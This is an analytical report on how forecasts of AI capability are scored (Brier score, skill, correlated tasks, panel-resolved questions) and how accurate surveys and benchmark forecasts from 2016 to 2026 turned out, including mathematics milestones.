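A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative number is worse than the reference. A forecaster who scores 0.045 on the physical tasks has a skill of only about 0.05 on them, while the same forecaster's score of 0.15 on the writing tasks gives a skill of 0.40.

The choice of base rate can change whether a forecaster beats the reference forecast. Suppose AI does 10 out of 50 tasks. Forecasting 20% for every task would have scored 0.16, but nobody knew that share in advance. If the best guess at the time was 40%, forecasting that for every task would have scored 0.20. A forecaster who scored 0.18 has a skill of 10% against the guess and −12.5% against the true share. The true share is a hard test because it relies on information the forecaster didn't have.

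Another option is to compare forecasters with each other. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that each day the website takes the difference between a person's Brier score and the median score of everyone with a current forecast. This adjusts for the difficulty of the question, but it shows only how well a person did relative to the others. If all the forecasters are too optimistic about robots, the least optimistic of them will still get a good score.

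With the Brier score, a group's mean forecast always does at least as well as its members do on average. If Ana gives a 20% chance that AI will do a task, Ben gives 60%, and AI does it, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their mean forecast of 40% scores better, at 0.36. A good score for a group therefore doesn't show that its typical member forecasts well.

A Brier score can also be split into three parts, which Waghmare and Ziegel call miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty:

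Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability to every writing task and another to every physical task.

| Kind of task | Number | Forecast | Share AI did | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 20 | 90% | 80% | 0.17 |
| Physical | 20 | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| All | 40 | | 45% | 0.13 |

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its tasks that AI did, which is (0.1² + 0²)/2 = 0.005. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of 45%. Both gaps are 35 points, so it is 0.35² = 0.1225. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks and is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.005 − 0.1225 + 0.2475 = 0.13.

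This forecaster has a skill of 47% against a base rate of 45%, but all of it comes from knowing that AI is better at writing than at physical work. The forecaster's skill is −6% among the writing tasks and exactly zero among the physical tasks. Measuring whether forecasters can tell which writing tasks AI will do first requires scoring the writing tasks separately.

The split is unreliable when there are few tasks. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten tasks a 50% chance, luck alone produces a measured miscalibration of 0.025 on average, five times the figure in the example.

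### Weighting the tasks

A simple average counts every task equally, so the score depends on which tasks are on the list. If a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.10 on eight computer games and 0.30 on two office tasks, the overall average is 0.14. If games and office work as categories get equal weight, it is 0.20. The equally weighted score is more relevant to paid work, but ideally the weights would reflect hours or pay.

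The weights may depend on the task but not on the outcome. Suppose a scorer gives double weight to each task that AI does, because successes seem more important. A forecaster who believes a task has a 30% chance would then get the best expected score by saying 46%. Scoring only successes is an extreme case that gives zero weight to every task AI hasn't done.

A scorer can also allow for what mistakes cost the person using the forecast. For instance, if being caught unprepared costs a translation agency four times as much as preparing for nothing, the agency should prepare whenever the chance of AI doing its work is above 20%. It could score forecasters by how much money it would have lost by following them. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 21% and 95% get the same score.

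### Why 32 tasks may count as four

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many outcomes. If AI succeeds at 70% of a large set of tasks, someone who forecasts 70% for each will beat someone who forecasts 60% by an average of 0.01 in Brier score. That gap reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 340 independent tasks.

AI's results on different tasks aren't independent, since one new language model may write essays, fix code and answer questions that its predecessors couldn't. If *n* tasks all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they give as much information about the mean as

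*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, that is 32/7.2, or about 4.4.

Suppose AI has done half of the 32 tasks. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error of that share would be 9 percentage points. Even a modest correlation between them makes it much larger. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the standard error is 24 points, so the result is a poor guide to how many tasks AI would have done if progress had gone slightly differently.

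Adding more tasks of the same sort hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.2, 320 tasks count as only 4.9 independent ones, and the total can never exceed five, however many tasks are added. It helps more to choose tasks that depend on different kinds of progress. If the 32 tasks came from eight unrelated fields, with four tasks in each and a correlation of 0.5 within a field, they would count as about 13. Forecasts made in different years also help, as long as they cover separate periods.

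Comparing two people on the same tasks doesn't remove the problem. If Ana is more optimistic than Ben about every task, one unusually good year for AI will favour her on all of them.

### When a panel decides the outcome

Some questions about AI are too broad for any test to settle. One way to score forecasts on them is to ask experts later what happened and treat their opinion as the outcome. LEAP does this for some questions and uses published data for others. FRI awards prizes for accuracy, so it needs outcomes to score the forecasts against. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys.

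One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would say at that point that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow. But when Murphy and colleagues first published the results, they described the 23% as the chance the average expert gave to the rapid scenario.

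The difference is easy to miss. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. Her average expectation for the share is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

That is her best answer if FRI scores the squared error, as titotal says it does. If FRI scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the median of her forecast. Both answers differ from the 20% chance she gives to rapid progress.

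Readers also cannot work out the probability from the share. An expert who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will agree on what happened. Another expert who gives the same answer may be certain that progress will be slow but expect half the panel to get it wrong.

A panelist can choose a scenario as the best match even if it didn't come true. For example, LEAP's slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who sees no such robots in 2030 would probably still have to choose "slow", because it is the closest of the three scenarios.

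FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't settle how respondents understood the question, which took up three and a half pages and which one experienced forecaster admitted to misreading. Probably some respondents gave the probability of the rapid scenario, and others gave the share of the panel they expected to choose it.

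According to titotal, FRI defended the format by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, so a direct question couldn't be scored. It also said that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. Both points are fair, but the first justifies adding a question, not leaving out the direct one. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario, then asking a separate question that FRI can score, such as which scenario most of the panel will choose.

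*Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a related method called reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgments. Researchers don't have to wait until 2030 to score these predictions, so they can use the method for events decades away. But forecasters who share a mistake can all score well, whereas a later panel at least has a chance to see what AI did. A forecaster who notices the mistake may also score better by predicting that the others will make it than by correcting it.

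Panel opinion works best when people want to know the opinion itself. In another LEAP question, forecasters predict what percentage of the panel will agree, by the end of 2030, that various weaknesses are serious limitations of the best AI systems. They can do this without also judging whether the panel is right.

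## How accurate were the task forecasts that researchers made from 2016 on?

The task forecasts from AI Impacts' first survey are now ten years old. As a group, the respondents were about right on how many of the 32 tasks AI would do in the first few years, but they were not very good at predicting which ones.

### The score after six and a half years

In February 2023 Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. He counted a task only if someone had publicly shown an AI doing it. He compared these verdicts with the fixed-probabilities answers for 5.5 years after the survey, rounded to 10%, 50% or 90%. His table gives everything needed to calculate the Brier score:

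| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches the 0.21 that Levermore reports. Another version of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), gives 0.19, also counting 10 tasks as done. The gap is small, since changing the judgment of whether a single task was done moves the score by 0.025 if its forecast was 10%.

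### Comparison with simple guesses

Levermore concluded that the experts did "a fairly good job". He pointed out that a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33. Both are easy to beat when AI has done fewer than a third of the tasks. The experts scored 0.2125, which is only 3% better than a forecaster who said 25% for every task (0.219) and 1% better than one who knew the true share and said 31% for every task (0.215).

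These comparisons are a little unfair to the experts, because nobody knew in 2016 that 25% or 31% would be a good guess. A fairer comparison uses the experts' own average. Drawing straight lines between each task's 10%, 50% and 90% dates gives an average probability of 29% at 5.5 years, or about nine of the 32 tasks. Giving every task that 29% would have scored 0.216, the same as the experts' separate forecasts for each task, read off the same lines. The experts would have done equally well by forecasting the overall share and ignoring the differences between tasks.

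The straight lines also show that rounding didn't worsen the experts' score, although Levermore thought it penalised them unfairly. Without rounding, their probabilities are higher for most tasks, which improves their score on tasks that AI had done and worsens it on the others. The two effects nearly cancel out, leaving the overall score slightly worse.

The experts had some idea which tasks AI would do first. On average they gave a 37% chance to the tasks that AI did and 25% to the ones it didn't. But a few large mistakes cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. The straight lines give an 80% chance that AI would beat the best players at Angry Birds, which Levermore judged it hadn't done. They give only a 14% chance that it would answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, which he judged it had.

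Levermore also tested whether different dates would have scored better. For dates 1.5 times further away, he reports a score of 0.26 in his summary and 0.27 in the main text. For dates 1.5 times closer, he reports 0.29. He took these results as a modest reason to trust the experts' dates. (The version with 0.19 gives 0.26 and 0.27 for these two tests, but its summary and main text disagree about which score belongs to which test.)

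His table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. Under his stated rounding rule, the later dates score 0.24 and the earlier ones 0.25. The later dates score 0.27 only if tasks that haven't reached their 10% date get a probability of 0% instead of 10%. So the original dates score better than either alternative, but only by 0.03 or 0.04. A forecast of 25% for every task also scores better than both alternatives.

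Finally, Levermore shuffled the dates randomly between tasks once, which raised the score from 0.21 to 0.31. If the experts had known nothing about which tasks would come first, shuffling should have made little difference on average. His shuffle scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is 0.27, and about 11% of them score at least as well as the experts did. That is weak evidence of skill, and weaker still because AI's results on different tasks are related.

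### How much depends on the verdicts

Levermore calls his verdicts somewhat subjective and gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks AI had done. If the true number was 7 and the three tasks he wrongly counted as done each had a 10% forecast, the experts' score would improve to 0.14. If it was 15 and the five tasks he wrongly counted as not done each had a 10% forecast, the score would worsen to 0.34.

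He thinks he probably counted too few tasks, because a lab may have been able to do a task without having shown it. Whether a higher count helps or hurts the experts relative to a simple guess depends on which tasks he missed. If he missed three, the score for saying 25% every time rises from 0.219 to 0.266, whichever three they are. If the experts put those three at 10%, as they did writing a good history essay, their score rises to 0.29, which is worse than the simple guess. Their score stays at 0.21, much better than the simple guess, if the missed tasks are ones they put at 50%, such as folding laundry.

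### Language and coding against games and robotics

It seemed to Levermore that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and more slowly than forecast in games and robotics. Adding up the straight-line probabilities for each kind of task supports this.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected after 5.5 years | Judged done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, answering questions and coding | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
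| Translation and phone banking | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Images, sound, music, mathematics and physics | 10 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The total is close to the forecast only because the experts underestimated progress in writing and coding and overestimated it in games. Some of the groupings are debatable. For example, explaining a computer's moves in a game is counted here as a language task but could be grouped with games, though moving it would not change the pattern.

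The forecasts about games may have done poorly partly because researchers lost interest in games. In 2016 games were a standard way to test AI, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Labs that have since moved on to language models have little reason to show that they can win at Angry Birds. Under the survey's definition, a task can be feasible even if no lab attempts it, so the experts may have been less wrong about games than the table suggests. Robotics is different, because a robot that could fold laundry as fast as a shop employee would be worth a lot of money.

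### The ten-year answers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the answers to both versions of the question. The ten-year answers to the fixed-years version reached their target date in 2026, so the two versions can be compared for the first time at a date that respondents were asked about.

In the fixed-probabilities version, 28 of the 32 tasks had a median 50% date within ten years. By Levermore's 2023 count, AI had done 10 of these. The other 18 have no agreed verdict, and the table shows how likely each group of respondents thought AI was to do them within ten years. The fixed-probabilities figures are rounded down as Levermore did, although most needed no rounding because the answer was exactly ten years.

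| Disputed task | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | 50% |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 50% | 30% |
| Provide phone banking as well as a person | 90% | 40% |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 50% | 25% |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 50% |
| Recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture | 50% | 25% |
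| Compose a song good enough for the US top forty | 50% | 27.5% |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 50% | 60% |
| Work out the laws of physics of a virtual world | 50% | 20% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 90% | 70% |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 90% | 90% |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 90% | 40% |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 50% |
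| Play a random computer game like a novice after 10 minutes | 50% | 25% |
| Beat the best Go players after as few games as they have played | 50% | 10% |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 90% | 55% |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 50% | 30% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 50% | 57.5% |

The wording makes some of these hard to settle. In the Go task, an AI may train on only as many games as the best human players have played. AI Impacts estimated this at about 50,000 for Lee Sedol, compared with perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo. A lab that wants the strongest Go program has no reason to accept that limit. The StarCraft task requires the AI to play from a video of the screen, so a win by a program that reads the game's data directly wouldn't count. The history essay has to "pass plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looks for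 copied text. Some detectors now also look for AI writing, and it's unclear from the survey whether an essay must get past those too.

Levermore allowed an extra year after each forecast date, to give labs time to build systems that were feasible by then. Under that rule, the ten-year forecasts can't be settled until the summer of 2027.

We can still calculate what the scores would be under different verdicts. The middle row below assumes that AI has done the first eight tasks in the table, which involve language, images and music, and none of the other ten. This assumption is a guess at the general pattern of progress rather than a verdict on each task.

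| Disputed tasks that AI has done | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | 50% for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The first eight | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| All 18 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The people who gave years expected AI to do about 18 of the 28 tasks within ten years, and the people who gave probabilities expected about 13. The first group therefore scores better if AI has done most of the tasks the groups disagreed on, and the second scores better if AI has done few of them. The groups score equally if AI has done about six typical tasks of this kind, or only three if those are phone banking, Go and the 20-minute Atari task, where the groups disagreed most.

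In the middle case, both groups score worse than someone who said 50% every time. The group that gave probabilities would have expected about five tasks too few. The group that gave years would have got the overall number about right but still scored badly, because they were too confident about games and not confident enough about language.

Seven of the 28 tasks involve writing, answering questions or coding, and the results for these seven don't depend much on the disputed tasks. AI had done six of them by February 2023. People who gave years expected AI to do 4.3 of the seven within ten years, and people who gave probabilities expected 3.0. The Brier score on these tasks is 0.18 for those who gave years. For those who gave probabilities, it is 0.27 if the essay task still counts as undone and 0.34 if it counts as done. Asking for a year clearly gave better forecasts on these tasks, though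 this could be only because it led people to expect AI to do them sooner.

### The 2018 survey

The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is harder to check. Respondents answered four calibration questions about events that might happen within three years. All respondents answered questions about driverless cars and DeepMind's future achievements. The fourth question was whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at Dota 2 for respondents at the Stockholm conference, and whether people would use deepfakes to affect the coming American elections for those at the Prague conference.

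The driverless car questions were whether level four cars would be available by the end of 2019 and level five cars by the end of 2021. A level four car drives itself in certain places or conditions, while a level five car can do so anywhere a person could. Nobody was selling a level five car by the end of 2021. The answer for level four is less clear. By late 2019, Waymo was carrying a small number of passengers around Phoenix without a driver, which may or may not count as "available".

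Whether the Dota 2 forecasts were accurate depends on the deadline. OpenAI's bots lost to professional teams in August 2018, a month after the Stockholm conferences, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

The paper doesn't report the probabilities that respondents gave, so readers can't calculate their scores from it, even with clear outcomes. Of the 157 experts, 41 answered 0% or 100% to at least one of the four questions. The researchers regarded such certainty as a mistake unless the person had inside information. They separated these experts from the rest when analyzing the longer-term forecasts, but found the results inconclusive.

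The survey's best-known short-term forecast was that AI could feasibly do 40% of human tasks by 2023. This can't be scored as worded, because the survey had no list of tasks, no rule for dividing work into tasks and no probabilities for the answers. Respondents' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves say leaves "minimal value for quantitative forecasting".

Choosing a measure afterwards can't settle whether the 40% forecast for 2023 was accurate, because the result depends on the measure. Eloundou and colleagues published their exposure ratings that year. Counting only the tasks that a chatbot alone could help people do in half the time or less gives about 15%. Adding half of the tasks that need extra software gives about 30%, and adding all of them gives roughly 45%. The forecast was much too high by the first measure and slightly too low by the third.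 None of these measures shows whether AI could do the tasks by itself, and they all leave out robots and software that doesn't use language models.

The respondents' starting estimate, that AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018, is just as uncertain, and nobody can check it either. Two people who both expected the share of tasks AI could do to double in five years would have given different forecasts for 2023 if they disagreed about the share in 2018.

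### Forecasts about mathematics

The surveys' largest errors may be in mathematics, which the ten-year check mostly leaves out. The check excludes four tasks because respondents put their 50% dates more than ten years away, and two of those tasks are mathematical. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, within 35 years, and of routinely proving publishable theorems within 50 years. Those asked for probabilities gave each of these two tasks a 5% chance within ten years.

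AI's progress since then makes both dates look much too late. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The Olympiad is a different contest, for high-school students, so this doesn't settle the Putnam question. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were solving open problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But people had posed those problems, and the theorem task requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself. If both tasks count as done, each 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90.

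Researchers still expected slow progress in mathematics at the end of 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for the first correct solution to each. Mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026.

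On 8 September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a second problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI says its proof constructs a case in which they do. This was one of several claims that year, and mathematicians have had more time to check some than others.

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | State of verification |
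|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian conjecture is false | July | Verified by the next morning |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | September | Not formally validated by late October, which could take several years |
| The Riemann hypothesis | November | A week old when a Dutch group listed it as resolved |

The Jacobian result, which Fortune (2026) covered, was quick to verify because it is a counterexample, and anyone can check whether a counterexample has the claimed properties. A long proof takes far more work to check because a gap could be anywhere in it. For Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, while the European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote two days after the announcement that it "may finally have been resolved". Todd estimated that formal validation would take several years.

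The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is another Millennium Prize problem. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November while working with internal Claude models. A week later, Brune and van Erven (2026) listed it in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* among problems resolved with substantial help from AI. A week is very little time to check such a proof, so for now it is safer to treat the result as a claim.

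How much of this work AI did alone is also debatable. Metz (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, reports that the model needed 88 hours, during which OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of AI agents. The European Mathematical Society adds that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng suggested. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes a clash between leading mathematicians over the result. Who deserves the credit matters for a forecast about what AI can do unaided, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

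A forecast with stricter terms could therefore remain unresolved for years. A 2024 Metaculus question about the Millennium Prize problems requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Navier–Stokes proof may never meet the requirement for independent work, even if mathematicians accept the proof in full.

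The AI Impacts milestone is looser because it requires solving a long-standing problem and lists the Millennium Prize problems only as an example. The Jacobian counterexample arguably met it in July 2026. Whichever result counts, AI reached the milestone about 28 years before the median date.

A 50% date of 2054 leaves some chance of success much sooner, so an early success doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was bad. The size of that chance depends on the shape of the curve. With the gamma curve of shape 2 from earlier examples, the chance by September 2026 is about 0.5%. If the chance of success is the same every year, it is about 4%. Either way, the Brier score is above 0.9. Some respondents must have given much earlier dates than the median, and they would score better.

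Levermore warned in 2023 that forecasters who are accurate about near-term tasks might not be accurate about distant ones. The mathematics forecasts are a reason to take that warning seriously. The 2016 respondents were about right on how many tasks AI would be able to do within 5.5 years, but they expected it to take half a century for AI to prove publishable theorems.

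## How accurate have forecasts of AI performance been since 2022?

The 2016 forecasts are hard to score because people can dispute whether AI has written a good enough essay. Since 2022, more forecasters have predicted scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a published scoring rule, so there is less to dispute. They have underestimated AI's scores more often than overestimated them. But some forecasts made a year ahead were close, and the evidence comes from a few related tests.

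### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the best AI scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

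| Benchmark | What AI has to do | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair open-source software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
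| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a baseline set by human experts scores 1. The last column covers the 127 to 149 people per question who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of these ranges contained the result, so the typical range was about the right width, though with only five outcomes that could easily be luck.

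The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that wins hacking competitions would attract scrutiny.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high. Respondents had argued that coding suits models trained to reason, that companies train specifically for this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were mostly right and finds the result slightly puzzling.

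People with low forecasts for OSWorld tended to think that AI would struggle to interpret the screen, but AI can do many of the tasks by typing commands. Epoch AI described the median forecast as fairly close when the best score stood at 66.3%. It later corrected that score to 72.6%, so the median was almost 13 points too low.

The two nearly perfect medians are less impressive than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. The overall median of 40% was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

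### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP, the monthly panel introduced earlier, asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" the same questions. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament on world events. The median forecasts in the table cover two measures and come from Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

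| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

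The panel forecast FrontierMath scores in summer 2025, half a year after the AI Digest survey, but its medians for the end of 2025 were further than the survey's from the result of 40.7%. The median expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, for an average quantile loss of 3.1 percentage points. The public's were 20%, 27% and 35%, for a loss of 5.4 points.

The panel's later forecasts look worse. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, already above the median expert's 75th percentile forecast of 93% for the end of 2030.

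The panel made its forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. At the start of that period, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That almost matched what experts had predicted for the end of the year, and a few panelists may have seen it before they answered. If the horizon kept doubling every 207 days, as METR originally estimated, it would be about 7 hours at the end of December and pass 8 hours in February 2027, roughly three years before the experts' median date for reaching 8 hours.

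LEAP also asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

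These scores are noisier than they look. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The problems also change every few months, and the question counts the best score on any set. Trying several models on several sets makes a lucky result much more likely, though probably not one as high as eight out of 15.

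In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. If the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 counts, the 2027 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. One reason some panelists gave low forecasts was that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made a yes by 2027 almost impossible.

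### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They finished forecasting shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI progress that followed:

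| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance the group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% over many questions, because progress would be faster than they expected half the time. If the four questions are unrelated, an average of 9.7% is much too low to be bad luck, since well-calibrated forecasters would average this low only about once in 1,000 tries. They would average as low as the experts did about once in 25.

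But the four questions are related, because two are about competition mathematics and a better language model raises scores on all of them. If a single cause decided every result, an average as low as the superforecasters' would happen one time in ten, and one as low as the experts' one time in four. The real case lies between unrelated questions and a single shared cause, so the superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI performance, while the evidence against the experts is weaker.

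The participants expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

### Metaculus on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its forecasts on AI. Its "community prediction" is the median of users' forecasts, while its "Metaculus prediction" gives more weight to users with good records.

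| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 questions about a number or date (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Saying 50%, or that every value is equally likely | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus published the review after a critic had called its performance on AI "near chance", based on a smaller set of questions. Its forecasts on the larger set showed some skill, 17% and 27% on the yes-or-no questions and more on the others. But the reference forecasts are easy to beat. A forecaster who knew that only a third of such questions resolve yes could get a Brier score of 0.22 by saying 33% every time.

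Metaculus also simulated the scores the community would get if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The Brier score was still worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations, so 64 questions are too few to show whether the community was badly calibrated. The scores also show little about how well people forecast AI's performance on tasks years ahead, because many of the questions concern laws, funding or export bans, and the scores average over the whole time a question was open, including the last days.

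*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts from a tournament with cash prizes, using the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because underestimates of AI's benchmark scores offset overestimates of other things, such as the number of new papers and the power of the largest supercomputers. Forecasts made two years ahead were about as accurate as those made less than a year ahead. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the range as equally likely.

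### Did nearly everyone underestimate AI?

Todd, a member of LEAP's panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that almost everyone, including himself, had expected too little progress. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic.

The review's timing favours this conclusion, because by October 2026 AI could already have passed a forecast for 2027 or 2030 but couldn't yet have fallen short of one. Todd's comparisons for LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% horizon both use forecasts for the end of 2026, and his main evidence on FrontierMath is that AI reached the level he expected in 2030 more than three years early. He gives his other FrontierMath forecast as 32% by the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so that forecast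 was probably for the end of 2025. If so, it was about nine points too low.

It is fairer to count only forecasts whose date has passed. This section includes ten with a numerical answer for a particular test: five from AI Digest, four from the 2022 tournament and LEAP's FrontierMath forecast for 2025. Seven were too low (the experts' forecast for QuALITY only slightly), two were almost exact and one was too high. Prieto's finding about benchmarks is consistent with this and comes mostly from an earlier period, which makes it more valuable than another result from 2026.

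The choice of questions also affects whether forecasters seem too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI progress. For example, Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 293 forecasters and resolved no. Someone who gave it a 20% chance would look too optimistic on that question, even if their best guess for the score was 30%, which was ten points too low. Several of Todd's other examples are about AI companies' revenue, which forecasters did underestimate, but revenue depends on prices and customers as well as on what AI can do.

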